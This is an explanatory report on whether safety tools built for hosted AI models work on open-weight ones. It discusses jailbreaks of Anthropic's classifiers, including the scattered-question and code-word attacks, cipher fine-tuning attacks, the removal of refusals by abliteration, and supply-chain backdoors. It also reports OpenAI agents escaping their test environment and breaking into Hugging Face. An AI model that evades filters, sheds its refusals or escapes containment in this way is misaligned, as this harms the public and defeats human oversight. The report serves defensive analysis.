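# Do Safety Tools Built for Hosted AI Models Work on Openly Distributed Ones?

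## Hosted models and downloadable models

To prevent misuse, AI developers filter queries and answers, ask customers to identify themselves, monitor accounts for signs of abuse, and train their models to decline harmful requests. They built most of these safeguards for hosted models, which stay on the provider's computers and which users reach only through an app or a programming interface (API). Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on a private machine, and alter it. Some safeguards still work on a downloaded model, others do not, and for several, whether they work depends on who holds the copy.

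### Weights, fine-tuning and open release

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a computer processes an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion of them. To run a model, a computer loads the weights, turns the user's words into numbers, and calculates a reply one fragment at a time. The code for this calculation is widely available, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the whole model.

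Hardware limits who can run the largest models, though only temporarily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research on the subject, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match the performance of frontier models (the most capable of the day) within a year or less. People can also pay a company to run an open-weight model for them. Epoch AI's database lists Fireworks, for example, as serving Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An open-weight model can therefore also be a hosted model, and its host can police its own customers but has no control over anyone who runs a separate copy.

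Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. It needs far less computing than the original training because the model already has its general abilities and only its behaviour has to change. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft in its house style. The same technique can teach a model to stop declining harmful requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have already produced thousands of open text models for that purpose. Some hosts also sell fine-tuning through an API, and several of the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used it to break safeguards. A host, however, can inspect the training examples and refuse the job.

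"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things, although news coverage often uses them interchangeably. Open-source software has public code that anyone can study, use, modify or share. *Openness as Antidote*, a guide from Columbia's Institute of Global Politics, explains that the term fits AI badly because an AI system also includes weights, training data and documentation, and a developer can publish any of these while withholding the rest. Many open-weight releases omit the training data. Licences also vary. Epoch AI's database marks Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted and Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 31B as restricted in use, but a licence is a legal limit and does not stop a downloaded copy from running. For misuse, therefore, publishing the weights matters most. The missing training data matters more to people who want to trust the model, because they cannot check what went into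 it.

### Six things a host can do

A company that keeps the weights on its own machines has six means of control that a publisher of weights gives up.

- It can identify the user. Hosts can ask for a name, a payment method or proof of profession, and they can restrict a model to people they trust. Anthropic did so in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. As its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, recount, the company opened the model to selected cyber defenders first.
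- It can see the query. Each request passes through the host's computers, where software or staff can examine it and keep a record. A downloaded model need not send anything back to its developer.
- It can block the answer, by placing a filter between the model's output and the user.
- It can limit attempts. Many ways around a safeguard depend on trying again. When testers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, met occasional refusals from the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, they got past them with a small number of repeats, as they describe in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A host can count refused requests and suspend the account. Nobody counts for a person who runs a private copy.
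- It can change the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version, and everyone who used the service got the correction.
- It can withdraw the model altogether.

Casper and colleagues compare the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights. When they wrote, the model had over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. OpenAI could not have reversed that release. Even if it had taken down the official files, existing copies would have kept working and their owners could have passed them on. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says halting downloads is still worthwhile because it slows the spread.

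The six controls do not make hosted models safe by default. Cleverly worded prompts can get harmful answers out of both hosted and open-weight models. The controls give a host a chance to notice and respond to these failures after release, while a publisher of weights has that chance only before release.

Most of the six work through external safeguards, which are protections around the model such as a query filter, a usage monitor or an account check. Built-in safeguards are part of the weights, so they are included in every copy. Refusal training is the familiar example, and another is removing dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. Some developers publish a filter alongside their weights, but the filter is still external because the person who runs the model can leave it off. AISI makes the same distinction in slightly different terms and describes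 external safeguards on open-weight models as trivial to disable.

Built-in safeguards are harder to remove, but not permanent. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful modification difficult. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort it takes to undo a built-in safeguard by changing the model.

### Hostile holders and honest operators

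Whether a safeguard works on an open-weight model depends heavily on whom it has to stop. Arguments about open-weight safety often go wrong because they mix two situations that need to be considered separately.

A hostile holder has the weights and wants the harmful output. Because this person also runs the model, an external safeguard would need the cooperation of the person it is meant to stop. This already happens. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and researchers have also found text models fine-tuned for malicious tasks. Only built-in safeguards offer any resistance against a hostile holder, and their value depends on how much time, skill and money it takes to remove them.

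An honest operator also has the weights but wants the safety protections. It might be a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company, or a business that wants a model no supplier can alter or discontinue. Hugging Face was such an operator in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI left their test environment and broke into its systems. Columbia IGP reports that Hugging Face could not determine the extent of the intrusion and contain it with closed models from American developers, so it turned to a Chinese open-weight model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the model as GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai.

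An honest operator faces threats from its own users, who may try to misuse the service, and from outsiders, who may hide instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. The downloaded model may also be compromised, a risk that is greater for the operator of an open-weight model than for the customer of a hosted one. Open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution, frequently across several jurisdictions. Casper and colleagues warn that any single participant in this chain can introduce harmful behaviour, such as a backdoor that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. Experiments have also shown that an operator can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on entirely innocent examples.

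An honest operator, however, has all six controls against misuse by its own customers, because it hosts the model for them. It can ask who they are, read and filter their requests, cap their attempts, swap the model for another and shut the service down. Tools built for hosted models should therefore work fairly well here, provided that the operator installs and maintains them, which a small organisation may not do. External safeguards released with a model are useful here, and AISI credits them with preventing accidents, stopping unsophisticated misuse and giving developers components to build into products.

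When an operator hosts an open-weight model, a determined user blocked by the operator's filter can download the same weights and run them without the filter. The filter still keeps the operator from supplying the harmful answer, but it protects the public much less. A claim that a safeguard "works on open-weight models" is therefore hard to assess until its maker specifies whom it has to stop.

### How far open-weight models trail hosted ones

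Downloadable models are months behind closed ones. If the gap were many years, losing the six controls would matter little, because a hostile user would get only old and weak capabilities. Researchers usually measure the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a set of tests and finding the date when a closed model first reached that score.

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks for two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own general tests. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch AI's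 estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compared releases on 3 December using a common scale from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Estimates of 6 to 12 months still circulate, and Casper and colleagues used them in March 2026, but they rest on sources from 2024 and 2025.

| Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag behind closed models | Source |
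|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release | Raschka |
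| Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days at release | Raschka |

How far DeepSeek V4 Pro trails closed models depends heavily on the test. On AISI's 70 short tasks, each testing a specific skill, it matched a closed model from five months earlier. AISI also ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on this than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was released. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore seems somewhat generous to DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI's estimate of eight months seems more plausible. AISI treats the long simulations as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also notes that when a run stalls, it cannot tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.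 AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so its tests probably understate their abilities slightly.

Scores for single models are imprecise too. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score of about 152, with an uncertainty range from 148 to 159, while the average gap between open and closed models on the same scale is only 8 points. An average over several releases is therefore more reliable than any one row of the table. The measured time lags may also be too short, because they start when a closed model becomes available and, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same score earlier in private. No public test can remove this bias.

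It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI's measured lag on cyber tasks has narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it found through most of 2025, but Epoch AI's general estimate rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. Raschka's list has no clear trend, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months because of tighter American chip controls and stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. This was a trade-press forecast, published only weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out with the shortest lag in the table.

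AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. A filter on a hosted model can keep a dangerous ability scarce only until someone publishes weights with a comparable ability.

In July AISI would not predict whether open models would repeat the jump in cyber ability that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. By late September, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities. Anthropic sells a competing product, and Barry's figure suggests that GLM-5.3 is closer to the models that preceded Mythos Preview than to Mythos Preview itself. But a model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous. In a further study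 that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

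## Query filters, monitoring and account controls

A company that hosts a model usually uses several safeguards. It checks the customer, screens both the question and the answer, and keeps a record that it reviews later. These steps depend on different conditions, which one example can illustrate. Suppose a customer asks a hosted model how to purify a restricted chemical.

### One request through a hosted system

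A host checks a customer's account before the customer can query the model. This check works only if people need the host's permission to reach the model, and someone who has the weights on a private machine does not. The check also works much better if banned customers cannot return under another name, but it is doubtful that even hosts can prevent this.

The question then goes to an input classifier, usually a smaller language model that scores how likely text is to be harmful. Above a certain score, the host refuses the request or handles it differently. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for instance, passes cybersecurity questions to an older model, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. This works only if the question goes through the host's software before it reaches the model. On a private machine, the question goes through the user's own software, and the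 user chooses whether to add a classifier.

If the question gets through the filters, the model may still decline to answer because it was trained to refuse such requests. This refusal training is the only one of the steps that comes with the weights, and people can remove it with further training.

If the model does answer, an output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it, and the host can cut the reply off partway. This catches dangerous answers to innocent-looking questions. It requires the reply to pass through the host before reaching the customer. When the model runs on the customer's own computer, the customer can see every word as soon as the model produces it.

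The host also stores the exchange. Staff and software can later search the records for patterns that are not visible in any single request, such as a customer asking for a dangerous procedure in twenty harmless-looking parts over a week. To find such a pattern, the host must be able to link the stored requests to one person. A private user's computer may keep a log too, but the log belongs to the user, so the developer misses ordinary failures as well as misuse. Casper and colleagues note that researchers often cannot tell how people use open-weight models or what effects the models have, which makes it hard to weigh their harms and benefits.

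Finally, the host can close the account, which matters only if the customer still needs the service. If the review has found a new way around the filter, the host can also retrain the filter, and the new version applies to every customer's next request. This works because the host runs the only copy. An honest operator can rebuild these steps around a downloaded model, using a separate classifier, or guard model, as the filter.

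### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Anthropic has measured its own input and output classifiers in some detail. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of wording requests that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a subject. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reasoned that a novice building such a weapon would need many detailed answers and could not tell right answers from wrong ones, so an occasional success would be of limited use.

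Training the classifiers begins with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The chemical weapons version permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers in each category. Software then translates and paraphrases these examples and combines them with known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in different forms. Another model generates new attacks. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text to reduce false alarms, then fine-tune one Claude model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs. If a new threat appears, they can rewrite the list and generate new examples.

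The output classifier has a harder task because it must judge a reply before the reply is complete. After every token (a word or fragment of a word), it estimates the probability that the whole reply will turn out harmful. During training, the researchers compare each estimate with the correct label for the full reply and add up the errors. As training continues, they gradually replace the estimate at each position with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the classifier is used, since one high score ends the reply and the host cannot undo the decision.

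### What the 2025 tests found

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bounty programme run through HackerOne, which organises such programmes. Anthropic invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that extracted answers to ten forbidden questions. Participants knew how the system was built. After a first submission, most learned which answers had counted and could try once more. A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from the replies of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it earned at least half of that model's score.

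Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several attacks. One report's apparent universal jailbreak resulted from a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply.

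Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, objected to the target, arguing that a jailbreak that works on some of the questions would already reveal worrying gaps. The researchers answer that a long technical process needs many steps to go right. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.6%. This is a fair point about novices, but it is less reassuring about a trained chemist who is missing only one or two steps.

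A more basic problem with the prototype was that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service, which was too much for a commercial product. The researchers therefore built a second system with smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted content, and aimed it only at chemical weapons. They tested it on thousands of machine-generated attacks that used techniques missing from its training data. Without classifiers, 86% of the attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic later reported that 4.4% succeeded when the classifiers were in place. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

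These four figures come from a different system, which the bounty hunters never attacked, although the figures often appear next to the thousands of hours of human testing. They also depend on the narrower subject. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the original list of forbidden content, the system refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic.

The researchers also measured what each part contributed, using a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme. Attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with the usual safety training. An input classifier reduced the rate to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. The first two rates are probably low because participants had changed their questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers were no longer very harmful. The external safeguards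 still prevented far more attacks in this test than the model's own training did, but someone who has a copy of the model and wants to misuse it can run it without them.

Anthropic then ran a week-long public challenge in February 2025. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams shared $55,000 in rewards, and one passed all eight levels with a single universal jailbreak.

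### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that the first design handled badly in further testing. Some attackers scattered a forbidden question among harmless material, so the input classifier had nothing obvious to flag. Others got the model to reply in code words, which the output classifier could not decode because it worked without the question.

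Such tricks make the model's answers worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of very difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, respectively. An attacker may therefore get past the filter and receive bad instructions. The researchers were not much reassured, because the difference between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy less.

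Their first fix was an "exchange classifier", which scores the reply together with the question. It worked better but needed 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers. They then added a classifier that needs less computing to screen all traffic and pass about a tenth of it to the exchange classifier. Because this first stage refuses nothing itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying customers. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage looks for sensitive topics such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

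The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe. As a model writes, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each of them by a learned factor, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = σ(Wᵀψ + b)

Here ψ stands for the activations, W and b for the learned numbers, and σ for a function that squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it needs roughly 377,000 calculations per token for one mid-sized model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the scores over 16 tokens in training so that a single odd word does not trigger an alarm. In everyday use, the probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two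 scores.

The table gives the researchers' results for all four designs. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets passing answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the first design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals on ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
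| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (final version) | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final version almost certainly saves a great deal of computing. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The improvement in security is harder to judge because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the two-stage system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between one and two vulnerabilities, so finding one does not show that the final version is any harder to break. Taken together, the three newer designs do look more secure than the first. Testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the first design's rate. The comparison is rough because Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards between rounds.

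The refusal figures need similar care because the size of the drop depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports that the refusal rate fell 87%, from 0.38% in the 2025 study to 0.05%. But the first design in the table, which the researchers rebuilt and set to a stricter limit on false alarms, had a rate of only 0.073%. Compared with that rate, the drop is about a third.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak. Participants in the bounty programme did not find one for the two-stage system either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak is therefore limited evidence that a filter will withstand attacks.

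The probe uses numbers from inside the model, but it is an external safeguard because it is separate software that the model can run without.

### Why the number of attempts matters

How well a filter protects a model depends on both its error rate and how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose, hypothetically, that a filter misses 1% of harmful requests, that each attempt is independent, and that the host closes an account at the third flag. An attacker with one account fails only if the filter catches the first three attempts. The probability of that is 0.99³, or about 97%, so the attacker succeeds about 3% of the time.

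Suppose the attacker can make 500 attempts against the same filter with nobody watching. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, even though the filter is as accurate as before. A small service that installs a good filter but never closes an account would be in this position.

If the attacker runs the weights privately and deletes the filter, its error rate no longer matters. The first attempt reaches the model directly.

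Hosts care about identity because an attacker who could open new accounts freely would, by the same arithmetic, have an even chance of success with 23 accounts and three attempts on each. A host that neglects the account check, the filter or the ban weakens the other two.

Real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal, which improves their chances, but nearly every attempt fails on some questions. In the 2025 bounty programme, only four reports passed on the hardest question, compared with more than 30 on the easiest. The 3% and 99% figures illustrate a contrast and should not be taken as estimates for any real filter.

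In Anthropic's tests, Sharma and colleagues counted a participant as active only after at least 15 queries and three blocks. Active participants had therefore already reached the hypothetical host's limit on flags, and many continued for hours. The tests measured the filter with unlimited retries, but an ordinary customer who behaved like that would risk losing the account. The published results therefore probably understate the protection that a hosted service's whole system provides.

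### Fine-tuning as a hosted service

When a company sells fine-tuning through its API, the customer uploads examples, and the company trains a private version of the model but never gives the customer the weights. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) describes the usual safeguard, in which the company runs a classifier over the examples and rejects a set that contains too much harmful material.

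A company can screen a customer's training job only because the customer has to hand over the data. The company has to inspect the examples themselves, because the job's size and stated purpose can look much the same whether it contains a thousand examples of polite customer service or a thousand examples of compliance with dangerous requests.

Even that may not be enough, because an attacker can build a training set in which every example looks harmless but the whole set teaches the model to answer dangerous requests in a code. To catch this, the company also has to monitor how the customer uses the finished model. The paper tests several ways of doing so and gets the best results from probes much like Anthropic's. They detected such attacks with over 99% accuracy, but raised a moderate number of false alarms on some legitimate versions of the model. Because the company also controls the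 training run, it can mix safety examples into the training.

People who fine-tune downloaded weights choose the examples, run the training and use the result on their own machines, so the company has no data to screen, no training run to adjust and no later queries to monitor. The paper therefore treats hosted fine-tuning as fundamentally different from the open-weight case, and as giving an attacker fewer openings. Its results are not evidence that anyone can moderate the fine-tuning of downloaded models.

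### Taking a model back

When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in April 2025, customers did not have to install anything or agree to the change, because they all used the model on OpenAI's servers.

If gpt-oss-120b had a similar fault, OpenAI could at most publish corrected weights, and the original version would still be available. Careful operators would switch, but others might never hear of the correction or might not want to retest products they had built on the old version. Anyone who wanted the fault could also keep using the original.

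Outsiders found the GPT-4o fault, and they can also evaluate open-weight models. Casper and colleagues count easier research and testing among the main benefits of open release. Openness may well help people find faults sooner, though it makes fixes harder to deliver.

### When hosted filters block the wrong people

The comparison so far favours hosting, but a serious objection is that hosted filters fail too. Jailbreaks get some attackers past them, and the filters also block people with good reasons for asking. Hugging Face ran into the second problem in July 2026 while investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents.

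According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company's staff wanted AI agents to rebuild the timeline from it and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of genuine attack commands and malicious code.

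Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that one of the hosted models was Anthropic's Fable 5. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, said that the guardrails could not distinguish the company's defensive work from an attack. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on their own machines and, by the company's account, finished in hours what would normally take days. Running the model themselves also kept the stolen credentials inside the company, which no improvement to a hosted filter would have done.

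This is one company's account, and Hugging Face's business is sharing open models, but others have similar complaints. LeMagIT's *HugginFace montre comment les garde-fous des LLM nuisent à leur utilité* quotes a malware analyst who was so pleased with the open-weight Kimi K3 that he wondered why he was still paying Anthropic. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall in September that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. None of this measures how often hosted filters obstruct legitimate security work. Anthropic's refusal rates do not measure it either, because they are averages over all customers, very few of whom are analysing a break-in.

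A more accurate classifier would help only so much, because the text of a request often isn't enough to determine whether it is legitimate. A victim can use an attack log as evidence, but another attacker can use the same log as instructions. The host also can't rely on the customer's stated purpose. CNA notes that in recent AI-assisted break-ins, attackers persuaded models that the work was defensive.

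A host can check who is asking. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face published its account, OpenAI announced that it had admitted the company to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders more use of its models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, told CNA that the large developers should move towards this approach and away from refusing everyone alike. Only a host can offer this remedy, because it depends on the account check. It also came too late for the first days of the investigation. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model vetted and ready on their own machines before they need it, which seems sensible whatever access programmes exist.

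The company added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Its co-founder Clément Delangue went further on X, saying that defenders everywhere need more powerful models "without restrictions, especially open ones". The evidence better supports the company's narrower conclusion. The case shows that defenders benefit from open-weight models and that hosts should arrange access for defenders in advance. It does not show that hosted filters are useless, because nobody knows how many attackers they blocked.

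The best reply to the broader objection is that a host can see its failures and repair them, and Anthropic's record supports this reasonably well. Testers found the programming error that let text through after a flag. They also found the attacks that used scattered questions and code words, and the researchers redesigned the classifiers in response. Anthropic now runs a permanent bounty programme for universal jailbreaks, which makes sense only because it can change the system when someone reports one.

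These controls have limits. A successful jailbreak does not trigger the filter, so the host may learn of it only from a later review or from an outsider, if at all. Repairs can be slow, and a year passed between Anthropic's two papers. Repairs also don't affect answers that a customer has already saved. The break-in at Hugging Face began inside OpenAI, so filters and account checks aimed at customers would not have applied.

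## Refusal training once the weights are public

When someone runs a downloaded model without filters or monitoring, the safeguard that usually remains is refusal training.

### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only learned to predict text will continue almost any text, including a request for instructions to make a bomb. Developers first correct this with example answers. They write or collect replies of the kind they want, with helpful answers to ordinary questions and polite refusals of dangerous ones. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 report by the American broadcaster NPR, describes "legions of workers" who teach models when and how to refuse. The model assigns a probability to each token of the sample reply, and training adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities by reducing a quantity called the loss:

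loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the request and yₜ is the token at position t in the reply. As the loss falls, the model becomes more likely to refuse a dangerous request.

Examples cannot cover every situation, so developers add preference training. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. From many such choices, a separate scoring model learns to give each reply a score, r, so that:

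P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ is the same one that turns the total into a probability in Anthropic's probe. If a refusal scores two points more than a dangerous answer, the scoring model expects people to prefer the refusal about 88% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to write replies with high scores, but subtracts a penalty if its behaviour moves too far from where it started:

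objective = average score − β × (distance from the starting model)

A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Some methods have the same aim but train directly on the choices, without a scoring model.

Refusal training affects whether a model answers a question much more than it affects the knowledge stored in the model. Neither formula has a term for that knowledge. Training rewards the model for choosing a refusal over an answer, and the penalty discourages wider changes. The model also needs most of its chemistry knowledge to answer legitimate questions. Jailbreaks are good evidence that the knowledge survives, since a model that refuses a question will often answer a reworded version.

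Other kinds of late training can add real ability. Z.ai says on its GLM-5.3 page that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from training after the base stage.

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident. In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless instructions, and both models then complied with harmful requests more often. This is probably because such data consists almost entirely of helpful answers, so training on it reinforces complying but not refusing.

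Anyone who has the weights can also alter them on purpose so that the model stops refusing.

### Altered models in circulation

In May 2026, Financial Times journalists used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware, according to their article *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, reprinted in The Irish Times. The altered model answered a question the original had refused, about the lethal dose of a poison. The newspaper and the AI security company Alice also tested an altered version of Google's Gemma 3, which answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details, and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

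The tests show that the altered models comply. The article does not report whether the answers about weapons were correct or went beyond what a search engine would find, so the tests are weaker evidence of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people could already do.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the removal tool, told the Financial Times that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that these models had been downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of that model's release.

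NPR counted more than 6,000 models on Hugging Face that had been altered with abliteration, a technique for removing refusals, compared with about 600 in 2024. Researchers at NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that these models now outnumber those altered in other ways. The counts from NPR and Weidmann probably overlap, so they should not be added together. They are also a poor measure of the number of users, because one person can publish the same altered model in several sizes and formats, and automated systems can download a file repeatedly. The tenfold growth in two years is more informative than either total.

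WXXI News gives anecdotal examples of how people use these models. A user in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" model, and a member of a cybercrime forum recommended Weidmann's tool to someone who wanted help with scam calls. Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, worries less about the information than about the cheerful encouragement some altered models give users who describe violent plans.

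Altered models also have legitimate uses. Hunter thinks police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks, and Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, mentions cybersecurity research. Weidmann objects on principle to a few large companies deciding what a model may discuss. His objection is somewhat persuasive for topics that are merely controversial, but less so for working attacks on other people's computers.

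Google told the Financial Times that the technique used to alter its models was "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its open models before release. Researchers are trying to make refusals last longer, but someone with the right software can remove them from an ordinary refusal-trained model with little difficulty.

### What GLM-5.3 could do

Most of the models in those counts trail the frontier by a wide margin. GLM-5.3 was a more serious case because it was good at hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and warned that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of further safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai wrote on the model's page that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected".

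CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic followed on 29 September. The table combines their main results, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares them in detail. An exploit is a working attack on a software flaw.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
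| Binary Exploitation: full control of a program's execution | Anthropic | 4% of 100 tasks | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% |
| ExploitBench, best of three attempts, with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | Best US model: 100% |
| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | Best US model: 44.4% |

GLM-5.3 looks nearly equal to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's figures but well behind in CAISI's. Much of the difference comes from how the tests were scored and which models GLM-5.3 was compared with. CAISI compared it with the best American systems available in September and estimated that it was about four months behind them on cyber tests overall. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3's release, so the two assessments are roughly consistent.

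Small numbers make the results of Anthropic's second test uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both scored zero, and Anthropic took GLM-5.3's four successes as a sign that the model had crossed a threshold. But a model with a true success rate of 3% would still fail all 100 tasks about one time in twenty. The test is therefore weaker evidence of a difference between GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 than their scores suggest, and it cannot distinguish GLM-5.3 from Mythos Preview.

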